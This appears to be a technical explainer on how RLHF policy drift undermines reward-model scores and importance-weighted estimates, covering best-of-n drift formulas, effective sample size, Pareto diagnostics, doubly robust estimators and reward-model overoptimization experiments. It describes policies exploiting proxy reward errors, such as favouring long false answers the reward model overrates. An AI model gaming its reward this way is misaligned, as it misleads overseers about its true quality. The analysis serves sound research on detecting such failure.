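# How far a fine-tuned policy can drift before its reward estimates stop being reliable

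## The two estimates that drift can spoil

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to earn high scores from the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one component of post-training, which now also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

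As a language model trains, it begins to write responses that were rare or absent when people made their comparisons. It may also be learning from a batch that an earlier version of it produced. This drift can make two kinds of estimate unreliable. The first is the reward model's score, which estimates how good a single response is. The second is the averages computed over a batch, which estimate how well the language model does overall and which responses do better than that. The two go wrong for different reasons, and fixing one may not improve the other.

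### From labeled pairs to a trained model

Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers that people wrote. The resulting supervised model then writes several responses to each of many prompts, and labelers say which they prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors supplied the human data. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts, the comparisons 33,000 and the reinforcement learning 31,000. Labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

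The comparisons train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, a labeler has a 50 percent chance of picking y₁. The chance is 73 percent if y₁'s reward is one point higher and 88 percent if it is two points higher. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this is a modeling assumption about how people choose. Fitting the reward model means minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the labeled pairs. This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. The average includes only the labeled pairs, so the reward model's output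 is an extrapolation for responses unlike any that people compared.

In the last stage, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimizer makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) writes out the procedure formally. The difficulty is that the examples for human feedback come from the base model, while the final stage maximizes the learned reward averaged over responses from the new model.

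### A model with three possible responses

In reinforcement learning, a language model is called a policy. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Real policies cover an enormous number of responses, but suppose a user asks a factual question and only three are possible: A is short and correct, B is vague, and C is long and detailed. Training has changed the policy's probabilities from the first row of this table to the second.

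| | A (short) | B (vague) | C (long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, starting policy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Probability, current policy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Importance weight | 0.4 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Advantage, starting policy | +0.3 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| Advantage, current policy | −0.2 | −1.2 | +0.8 |

The advantage of a response is its reward minus the policy's average reward for the same prompt, so it depends on the policy as well as the response. The average is 0.7 for the starting policy and 1.2 for the current one. Response A was therefore better than average at the start and is worse than average now, although its reward has not changed. Nobody knows the exact average in practice, so a common method samples a group of responses to the prompt and uses their mean reward. Some algorithms also assign an advantage to each token (a word or word fragment).

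The importance weight of a response is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. These weights make it possible to estimate the current policy's average reward using only old samples. Multiplying each reward by its weight and averaging over the starting policy's responses gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1.2, which is the current policy's average reward.

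Several quantities measure the distance between the two rows. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the importance weight under the current policy, about 0.54 nats here (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the weights under the policy that produced the data, about 1.8. The effective sample size, or ESS, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For a hundred responses from the starting policy it is about 36, meaning they are worth roughly as much as 36 responses from the current policy. The ESS doesn't depend on the rewards, so it is only a guide to how reliable the reward estimate is.

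This reweighting needs overlap, meaning the old policy must give enough probability to whatever the new policy does. If the starting policy had written A 60 percent of the time, B 40 percent and C never, the weighted average would settle at 0.2 instead of 1.2, however many samples went into it. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes the strict form of this condition, in which the behavior policy can produce every response under consideration that the current policy can. Language models usually give every token some positive probability, so the strict form tends to hold in theory, but in practice it matters how small that probability is.

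### Four policies and three tools

The example has one old policy. A training run has up to three, and they are easy to confuse.

| Policy | Role | Tool that compares the current policy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data policy | Wrote the responses that people labeled for the reward model | None |
| Behavior policy | Wrote the batch now in use for an update or an evaluation | Importance weights and, normally, clipping |
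| Reference policy | Fixed anchor, usually the starting model | KL penalty |
| Current policy | The model in training, as it stands now | |

On the first update of reinforcement learning, one model can serve as the current, behavior, reference and data policy. After that, the current policy changes, the behavior policy lags behind it, and the reference policy stays fixed. The data policy also stays fixed unless developers collect new comparisons. InstructGPT's developers collected some. Most of their comparisons came from supervised models, but a minority came from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

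Staleness is the number of updates by which the behavior policy lags the current policy. Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice, and systems that generate and train at the same time on separate machines add more staleness. Numerical precision can also cause a mismatch. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, point out that the software that samples responses and the software that trains on them can differ in precision, so even a new batch comes from a slightly different policy than the one being trained.

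Importance weights correct for this gap. Clipping limits how much the optimizer can gain by widening it. Once an update has pushed a token's weight past a fixed band around 1, say 0.8 to 1.2, pushing it further brings no further gain. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) showed that the "old policy" in the usual algorithm serves two purposes. Importance weights need the behavior policy, because it generated the samples, while clipping needs only some recent policy, because it controls how fast the policy changes. In both cases the reference policy moves along with training. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that clipping is not a hard limit. Even if it were, and no batch could raise the probability of C by more than 20 percent, nine batches could take C from 0.1 to 0.5.

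The KL penalty subtracts from the reward a multiple, β, of the log-ratio between the current policy's probability and that of a fixed reference policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives one purpose of the penalty as keeping the policy near "the range where r is valid", where r is the learned reward, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives much the same reason. But that range depends on the data policy, while the penalty measures distance from the reference policy. Using the reference policy in place of the data policy is reasonable when the two are similar models, as they mostly were for InstructGPT, but less so the more they differ. Even when they are the same, the penalty only discourages distance and doesn't test whether any score is right.

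### Reward error

Suppose C, the long and detailed answer, is false, and a careful judge would score the three responses 1, 0 and −1. The reward model has learned to score detail highly, so it gives C a 2.

When the policy writes C one time in ten, this mistake inflates the average reward by 0.3. When it writes C half the time, the same mistake inflates the average by 1.5. The reward model has not changed, but its average score, the proxy reward, rises from 0.7 to 1.2 while the true average falls from 0.4 to −0.3. This pattern, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, is called overoptimization. Sampling more responses from the current policy does not help, because even a million would only give a more precise estimate of the proxy average, 1.2.

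The usual check on a reward model would give little warning. The reward model correctly orders 69 percent of pairs of different responses from the starting policy, because most pairs consist of an A and a B. That is close to the rate at which InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another, about 73 percent. But it correctly orders only 19 percent of pairs from the current policy. Recalibrating does not help much either. Subtracting 0.3 from every score, which the Bradley-Terry formula permits, makes the average score exactly right for the starting policy, but the average for the current policy is still 0.9, when the true average is −0.3. Even after this correction, the reward model does not *transport*, meaning that it does not stay correct on average when the responses come from a different policy.

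This can happen even when the batch is not stale. Suppose the behavior policy is one small update behind, with probabilities 0.22, 0.31 and 0.47. The importance weights then lie between 0.91 and 1.06, clipping never applies, and a hundred responses have an ESS above 99. The batch is excellent by these measures, but training on it still makes the model more likely to give false answers. A KL penalty would slow this without reversing it. Lambert shows that, for a given β, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is proportional to the reference probability times e^(reward/β). With the starting policy as reference and β = 1, C's probability ends up at about 0.30 instead of 0.5. The true average is then 0.25, which is better than −0.3 but still worse than the 0.4 before training.

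The true score is hard to obtain outside a made-up example because human judgments are too expensive to collect throughout a training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human labelers and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They trained a smaller reward model on the large model's choices, then trained the policy on the smaller model's score, the proxy reward. With this setup, they could compute the gold reward at any point.

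### Sampling error

Now suppose the scores are right. C is a good answer and deserves its 2, so the current policy's true average is 1.2. But the only data are ten responses from the starting policy.

If the ten responses are five As, four Bs and one C, the weighted estimate is exactly 1.2. With a fifth B instead of the C, the estimate is 0.2, and with a second C instead of one of the four Bs, it is 2.2. The chance of drawing no C is about 35 percent, and a batch without one badly distorts the advantages. Response A is 0.2 below the current policy's average, but measured against an estimate of 0.2 it appears to be 0.8 above. The update will then make A more probable when it should make it less probable, even though every score in the batch was correct.

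Unlike reward error, this error shrinks with more data, provided the old and current policies overlap. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.93 with ten old responses and 0.09 with a thousand. Ten responses from the current policy would give 0.28, so the old responses are still valid samples, but drift has made each one much less informative.

Longer responses make the problem worse, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the current policy makes each of 500 tokens just 1 percent more probable, the weight of the whole response is about 145. Common algorithms avoid such large weights by weighting each token only by its own ratio. Fakoor and colleagues note that this biases the gradient. Per-token weighting therefore replaces one kind of estimation error with another, and it doesn't affect whether the rewards are right.

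Training on mathematics shows sampling error by itself, because a program can check the model's final answer against a known one. This setup is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A poorly written checker can still accept bad work, but there is no learned reward model or set of human comparisons to become unreliable as the policy moves. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, which Lambert connects with longer training runs and with rewards that are less prone to overoptimization. Fakoor and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their experiments. The batch can still come from an older policy, though, and a correct grade on a solution that the current policy would hardly ever write carries little information about the current policy. If anything, developers have more reason to use such batches here, because a reasoning model may produce 10,000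 to 100,000 tokens or more per answer, and machines that wait for the slowest answer before every update spend much of their time idle.

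## Best-of-n sampling: a worked calculation of drift and usable data

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without training it. The starting policy writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This selection changes the probability of each response, so best-of-n is a new policy, and it moves further from the starting policy as n grows. Researchers can only estimate how far reinforcement learning has moved a policy, but they can calculate the drift of best-of-n from n alone. This makes it easy to compare the KL divergence with the amount of old data that remains usable. The comparison covers only sampling error; testing whether the highest-scoring response is really the best requires experiments with gold rewards.

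### Drift and effective sample size as functions of n

Let u be a response's score percentile, meaning the fraction of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. A single response from the starting policy is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses lands below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The starting policy's density is 1 everywhere, so the ratio of the two, the importance weight, is

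w(u) = n·uⁿ⁻¹.

With n = 4, a response at the median has a weight of 0.5 and one at the top has a weight of 4. With n = 256, the weight is about 0.0005 at the 95th percentile, 20 at the 99th and 256 at the top. Nearly all the information about best-of-256 therefore comes from the top one or two percent of the starting policy's responses.

The KL divergence is the average of log w over best-of-n responses. Since log w = log n + (n − 1)·log u, and log u averages −1/n under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the result is

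KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For the ESS, the relevant average is that of the squared weight over the starting policy's responses. Integrating n²·u²ⁿ⁻² from 0 to 1 gives n²/(2n − 1). The weights themselves average 1, so their variance, the chi-squared divergence, is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. In a large sample of m responses, the sum of the weights is close to m and the sum of their squares is close to m times the mean squared weight. The ESS is then m divided by the mean squared weight, and as a fraction of the sample it is

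ESS/m = 1/(1 + chi-squared) = (2n − 1)/n².

| n | KL (nats) | ESS, best-of-n | ESS, normal log weights | exp(−KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 44% | 28% | 53% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12% | 2.5% | 16% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.1% | 0.17% | 4.2% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.1% |

The KL formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), although researchers had long quoted it as exact. The derivation above treats u as continuous, which works if the starting policy almost never writes the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.013 nats when n is 256 and δ is one in ten million. Their counterexample is a model with only two responses, each with probability one half. Its KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however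 large n becomes, and its ESS settles at 50 percent instead of falling toward zero. The table therefore overstates the drift on a yes-or-no question, though it suits long answers.

### KL limits the ESS but does not fix it

Now suppose that a policy's log weights follow a normal distribution with variance s². This is plausible for long responses, because a response's log weight is the sum of its tokens' log weights. The weights must average 1 over the old policy's responses, so the mean log weight must be −s²/2. The KL divergence is then s²/2 and the mean squared weight is exp(s²), so the ESS fraction is exp(−2·KL). The fourth column of the table shows this fraction at the same KL as best-of-n. At 4.55 nats, 10,000 old responses are equivalent to about 78 new ones under best-of-256 but only about one if the log weights are normal, so the two cases can't be told apart from the KL alone.

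It does rule out anything much better than best-of-n. The proof uses the Rényi divergences, a family of distances with a parameter α, the order:

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log(average of w^α over the old policy's responses).

As α approaches 1, D_α approaches the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of the mean squared weight, log(1 + chi-squared). van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that D_α never decreases as α rises. It follows that KL ≤ log(1 + chi-squared), and taking exponentials and inverting gives

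ESS/m = 1/(1 + chi-squared) ≤ exp(−KL).

The result also follows more directly, because the mean squared weight under the old policy equals the mean weight under the new one, and the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound on D_α for best-of-n at every order α. At α = 2, the bound reduces to log(n²/(2n − 1)), which matches the calculation above.

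A policy reaches the limit exactly when every response it writes has the same weight. For example, a policy that draws at random from the top 1/95 of the starting policy's responses has a KL divergence of log 95, or 4.55 nats, and an ESS fraction of 1/95. Best-of-n comes close to the limit. For large n, its ESS fraction is about 2/n, and the limit is about e/n, or 2.72/n.

KL divergence sets no positive lower bound on the ESS fraction. Consider a policy that gives a response at percentile u the weight 1/(2√u), which favors low-ranked responses. Its KL divergence is only 0.31 nats, less than half that of best-of-4, yet its mean squared weight is infinite and its ESS fraction is zero. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which studies importance sampling for rare events, likewise describes the gap between exp(KL) and 1 + chi-squared as unbounded. A language model with a length limit has finitely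 many responses, so its mean squared weight is finite as long as the old policy can produce every response the new one can, but it may still be far too large for any practical sample size.

### How many old samples an estimate needs

A finite sample can be large enough even when the mean squared weight is infinite at a small KL, because a few enormous and extremely rare weights can dominate the variance without affecting most estimates. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, therefore measured the average absolute error instead of the variance and found that the required sample size is roughly exp(KL).

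Their theorem has two halves. Write L for the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. With m = exp(L + t) old samples, the average absolute error of the weighted estimate is at most

R · (e^(−t/4) + 2·√P(log w > L + t/2)),

where R is the root mean square of the reward under the new policy and P is a probability under the new policy. With only m = exp(L − t) samples, even the simplest estimate fails. The average weight should be 1, but the chance that it reaches 1 − δ is at most e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

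Both halves are informative only if the log weights of the new policy's responses stay close to their average, L. Best-of-n meets this condition because, for large n, its log weights have a standard deviation of just under 1 nat and none exceeds L by more than 1 nat. If the log weights are normally distributed, their standard deviation is √(2L), which is about 3 nats when L is 4.55. The threshold is then imprecise, since sample sizes within one standard deviation of it range from about 5 to 1,900.

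Even under good conditions, exp(KL) is only the sample size at which estimation starts to become possible. For best-of-256 it is about 95. With 95 old responses, the standard error of the average weight is 1.16, which is larger than the true value of 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 12,700 responses. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker and would require about 945,000 responses to reduce the error to a tenth of R. *Beyond exponential tilting* traces this to the first term of the bound, which shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size instead of the usual square root. Chatterjee and Diaconis wanted matching upper and lower thresholds and did not try to make the error bounds tight.

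Estimating rare behavior takes more data. To estimate the frequency of a rare event under the new policy with small relative error, an evaluator must base the sample size on the KL divergence of the new policy restricted to that event. If both policies write a dangerous answer once in a thousand responses, and each such answer is equally likely under both, there is no drift, but the restricted divergence is log 1,000 and the threshold is a thousand samples. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) covers this case and gives a single necessary and sufficient condition that closes the gap between the two halves of the theorem.

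### Healthy readings from samples that miss the point

All these results use the true distribution of the weights. In practice, an evaluator computes the ESS from the weights in the batch, and the batch may not contain the responses with the largest weights.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give an extreme example, adapted here to responses. Suppose the old policy chooses evenly among a million responses, and the new policy writes one of them half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest. The favored response has a weight of about 500,000, and every other response has a weight of 0.5. A batch of 1,000 old responses has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the favored one. All its weights are then equal, so the measured ESS is 1,000, the maximum possible. The correct figure, using the true mean squared weight, is 0.004. The KL divergence is 6.2 nats and exp(KL) is only about 500, so the batch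 of 1,000 also passes that test. It passes because the condition on the log weights fails badly, with half of the new policy's responses having a log weight of −0.7 and the other half about 13.

The problem is still visible in the average weight, which is 0.5 when it should be 1. Anyone who can compute both policies' probabilities can check this, but the ESS formula divides the average out. An alternative ESS formula in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) divides the sample size by the exponential of a KL divergence computed from the normalized weights. It would also return 1,000, because it uses the same weights.

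*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces such failures to the formula's derivation. The ESS is defined as the number of samples from the new policy that would estimate a given quantity with the same variance as the weighted estimate, so it depends on the quantity. The derivation ignores the bias of the weighted estimate and then makes two Taylor approximations, after which the quantity drops out and only m/(1 + chi-squared) remains. The last step replaces the true averages with sample averages. The result always lies between 1 and m, so it can't reveal an infinite variance, for which the correct ESS is 0. It also takes no account of where the samples lie.

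The three-response example from earlier shows how much the quantity being averaged can matter. Ten old responses have an ESS of about 3.6 by the formula. For the plain weighted average of the reward, they are equivalent to only 0.9 responses from the current policy, because the response with the largest weight also has the largest reward. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by ten (self-normalization) gives the kind of average the formula was meant for, and raises the equivalent number to about 3.9.

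Chatterjee and Diaconis object to judging by estimated variance on similar grounds. In their main illustration, the old policy is 100 fair coin flips and the new policy is 100 flips that come up heads 70 percent of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which corresponds to about 3,700 samples. A sample size based on the true variance would be 2.8 million, which is overcautious. But the variance estimated from the sample is usually too low. A typical old draw has 50 heads and a weight of 0.00016, and the best of a thousand draws usually has around 66 heads, while the new policy gets more than 66 nearly 80 percent of the time. Almost all the weights in the sample are tiny, so their measured spread is tiny too. In the simulation, which went up to a million draws, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small even where the actual error was large.

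They also prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size at which any pair of policies, however far apart, will probably pass this test. That size can be up to about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the simulation is the better practical evidence. The proof covers the plain estimated variance. They suspect that self-normalized measures, which include the ESS, have the same flaw, but they could not prove it. They propose averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated batches and requiring that average to fall below a threshold such as 1 percent. This detects the problem with the coins, but their example of the single favored response shows that it can also fail.

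### Reading the tail of the weights

Since the danger lies in large weights that have not yet appeared, a better diagnostic would extrapolate from the large weights that have. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, do this in three steps:

1. Sort the m weights and select the largest ones. The number to select is 0.2·m or 3·√m, whichever is smaller, which comes to 189 for a batch of 4,000.
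2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the selected weights. This is a standard family for the upper tails of distributions, and it has a shape parameter k.
3. Compare the estimated k with a threshold that depends on m.

A larger k means a heavier tail. If k is above 0, the fitted distribution has finite moments only up to order 1/k, so the variance is finite when k is below 0.5 and the mean is finite when k is below 1. The threshold for k is 1 − 1/log₁₀(m) or 0.7, whichever is smaller, where m is the number of samples. That gives 0.5 for 100 samples, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for more than roughly 2,000. Solving the first expression for m gives a minimum sample size of 10^(1/(1−k)), which is 100 when k is 0.5, about 2,200 when k is 0.7 and ten billion when k is 0.9. The error also shrinks more slowly as k rises. When k is 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many samples, rather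 than four times as many.

R Documentation's *Diagnostics for Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)* treats the estimate and its standard error as reliable when k is below the threshold. A k between the threshold and 0.7 is possible only with a small sample, and more samples may help. Between 0.7 and 1, the estimate and its standard error have a large bias, and at 1 or above they are not well defined. It also warns that the ESS is overoptimistic once k exceeds the threshold. Older advice used fixed cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.7.

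A test for infinite variance can be useful even when the weights have a finite maximum, as a language model's do. Vehtari and colleagues argue that a maximum helps little when it is far larger than any weight in the sample. They drew 10,000 samples from a bell-shaped distribution with slightly heavy tails to estimate a normal distribution, and increased the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. The weights had a maximum in every case, but by 128 dimensions only a few samples had a weight noticeably above zero, and k correctly indicated the problem. At 1,024 dimensions the maximum was about 2 × 10⁷⁷.

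Best-of-256 behaves the same way. With 4,000 old responses, the 189 largest weights run from about 0.001 to about 240. Only a very heavy tail can fit that spread, so k comes out far above 0.7. With a million responses, the largest 3,000 weights run from about 119 to 256. These are all close enough to the maximum possible weight of 256 that the tail no longer looks heavy, and the ESS is about 7,800.

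The diagnostic can still miss a large weight if the sample contains no sign of it. In the example with one favored response, the selected weights all equal 0.5, so there is no tail to extrapolate. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but report that they have not encountered such a case in their simulations and applications, except with very small samples.

### Truncating large weights

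A common remedy for large weights is to cap them. In 2008, Edward Ionides proposed capping weights at √m times their average, so that the cap grows with the number of samples, m. The estimate then has finite variance even if the original weights don't. But the cap also biases the estimate, because it removes some of the new policy's probability from the responses whose probability it raises by the largest factor.

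Whether this is worthwhile depends on the sample size. Suppose every response earns a reward of 1, so the correct average is 1, and an evaluator estimates that average for best-of-256 with a plain weighted average.

| Old responses | Cap | Standard error, no cap | Standard error, with cap | Bias, with cap | Total error, no cap | Total error, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.13 | 0.12 | −0.84 | 1.13 | 0.84 |
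| 4,000 | 63 | 0.18 | 0.09 | −0.41 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard error and the squared bias. With 100 responses, the cap reduces the total error, but the estimate remains useless. With 4,000, the cap halves the standard error but more than doubles the total error. An evaluator who reported only the standard error would see an improvement in both cases. Vehtari and colleagues also found Ionides's rule too severe in many of their experiments. Their alternative replaces the largest weights with evenly spaced values from the fitted Pareto distribution, which usually introduces less bias. In their analysis, even this gentler adjustment produces more bias than variance once k exceeds 0.7, which is one reason they set the threshold there.

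### The doubly robust estimator

Another approach leaves the weights alone and gives them less to do. It uses a predictor, a model that guesses the reward of any response. An evaluator could average the predictor's guesses over the new policy's responses and stop there, which is the plug-in estimate. The doubly robust estimator adds a correction from old responses whose rewards are known:

estimate = average guess over the new policy's responses + average of w × (actual reward − guess) over the old responses.

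The estimator is called doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the weights or the predictor is right. When the weights are right, the correction cancels the predictor's errors on average, however bad the predictor is. The differences in the second term average zero if the predictor is right, so errors in the weights don't bias the estimate.

In the three-response example, suppose that the correct rewards are 1, 0 and 2 and that a predictor guesses 1, 0 and 1.5. The plug-in estimate for the current policy is then 0.95, but the true value is 1.2. Response C makes up a tenth of the old responses, has a weight of 5 and is underestimated by 0.5, so the correction averages 0.25 and brings the average estimate to 1.2. With ten old responses, the standard error is 0.24, compared with 0.93 for weighting alone. If a batch contains no C, the corrected estimate is 0.95, while weighting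 alone gives 0.2. The estimator still needs overlap, because if the old policy never produced C, the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 0.95 in every batch.

### A test on mathematics problems

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, tested these estimators on best-of-n itself. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with three small language models and two reward models to pick the winners. They stored 512 responses to each of 3,973 problems, revealed whether one randomly chosen response per problem was correct, and estimated the accuracy of best-of-n from those 3,973 grades. Because they had graded all the stored responses, they could compare each estimate with the true accuracy. Their method doesn't need the model's probabilities because the weight depends only on a response's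 score percentile, which they estimated by ranking the graded response against the other 511.

The ESS was about 25 at n = 256 and about 10 at n = 512, while the formula (2n − 1)/n² predicts 31 and 15.5. Most of the shortfall comes from estimating the percentile with only 511 other responses. Repeating the calculation with the estimated weights, and assuming no ties, gives 23 and 8. The measured values are slightly higher, probably because some responses were identical. At n = 512 without ties, only the top response in each pool has any weight, so about 0.2 percent of problems should contribute, but 0.5 percent did. Repeated responses reduce drift, as in the two-response model of Beirami and colleagues.

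The table gives the range over the six combinations of language model and reward model at n = 256. Accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the intervals should contain the true value 95 percent of the time.

| Estimator | Typical error (root mean square) | Width of 95% interval | How often the interval held the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 0.16–0.20 | 0.63–0.74 | 92–95% |
| Doubly robust | 0.04–0.10 | 0.13–0.36 | 75–90% |
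| Plug-in | 0.01–0.10 | 0.001–0.007 | 0% |

The weighted estimator did not overstate its precision, but an interval 0.7 wide is nearly useless for an accuracy between 0 and 1. The doubly robust estimator cut the typical error by a factor of about 1.5 to 5, but its intervals were too narrow. Chatterjee and Diaconis gave the likely reason. When the correction rests on about 25 effective responses, a batch can easily lack the predictor's worst mistakes, and the estimated variance then misses them too. The plug-in estimate had the smallest error in all six cases, because its steady bias of a few percentage points added less error than the noise in the correction. But its intervals never contained the true accuracy for n of 4 or more, and without the correction an evaluator could not learn how large the bias was.

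The doubly robust estimator also depends on a decent predictor. In a synthetic test at n = 256, Schweisthal and colleagues made the predictor badly wrong about the rare responses that best-of-n favored. The plug-in estimate was off by 0.37. The doubly robust estimate had almost no bias, but its intervals were wider than simple weighting's (0.46 versus 0.38).

Sampling error of this size leads to bad choices of n. With one of the reward models, the strongest language model, Qwen3.5-4B, was most accurate at n = 1. Choosing the n with the highest estimated accuracy lowered the true accuracy in 77 of 100 trials with the weighted estimator and in 73 with the doubly robust one. Schweisthal and colleagues then allowed a larger n only if the lower end of a confidence interval showed an improvement over n = 1. Harmful choices fell to 1 in 100 with the weighted estimator and 14 in 100 with the doubly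 robust one. The 14 remained because the doubly robust estimator's intervals are narrow. The cautious rule also reduced the gains where best-of-n worked well. For the language model Gemma-2-2B with the better reward model, n = 256 raised accuracy by 23.7 percentage points, while the cautious rule raised it by 20.6 points with the doubly robust estimator and 16.2 with the weighted one.

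## Gold-reward experiments: when the true reward peaks and falls

Gold-reward experiments can show whether the responses a policy now produces more often are any good, while the best-of-n formulas give only the distance the policy has moved. Experimenters can use the gold model to score as many fresh responses from the current policy as they want, so sampling error is small and nearly all of the gap between proxy and gold reward is reward error.

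### Optimizing against a small imitation of a large reward model

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They collected 100,000 comparisons and labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred in each. They kept a tenth of these for validation and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, or PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT. They used a KL penalty in only one set of PPO experiments.

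One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. The top-scoring response among 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The top-scoring response among 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model evidently makes errors too.

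Scores on single questions jump around like this, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve. As the policy drifts, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward rises, peaks and often falls. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues fitted the average gain in gold reward with two formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d·(α − β·log d)

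The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward improves, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, before they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula is the best of several they tried. It can't hold for very small drift, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

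Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, it is α − β·log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values of d gives the rest of the table.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α²/4β² | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold gain at the peak | α²/4β | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
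| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

Both curves are fairly flat near the top. Under the best-of-n formula, a policy has 91 percent of the maximum gain at half the peak KL and 83 percent at twice the peak KL. The figures for reinforcement learning are 95 and 92 percent. If the formulas hold, a KL budget that is wrong by a factor of two loses little of the gain. An error of a factor of four matters more, especially if the budget is too high. Best-of-n has 75 percent of the maximum gain at a quarter of the peak KL and none of it at four times the peak KL.

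The proxy reward stops being a good estimate well before the peak. If it rose in a straight line with the initial slope of the best-of-n gold curve, it would show a gain of α²/2β at the peak, exactly twice the true gain. The measured proxy scores did rise roughly linearly with d, although Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted them well. A developer who stops at the peak would therefore get the best policy available from that proxy but might overestimate its improvement by a factor of about two.

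Random noise in the proxy doesn't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error and both are normally distributed. Among responses with a given proxy score, the average gold reward is then

average gold + (proxy score − average proxy) × Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, the gold reward rises half as fast as the proxy and never falls. The measured gold reward did fall, so either the errors have some other distribution or they grow as the responses become less like the ones in the comparisons. Gao and colleagues think the second explanation accounts for most of β. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

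### What moves the peak

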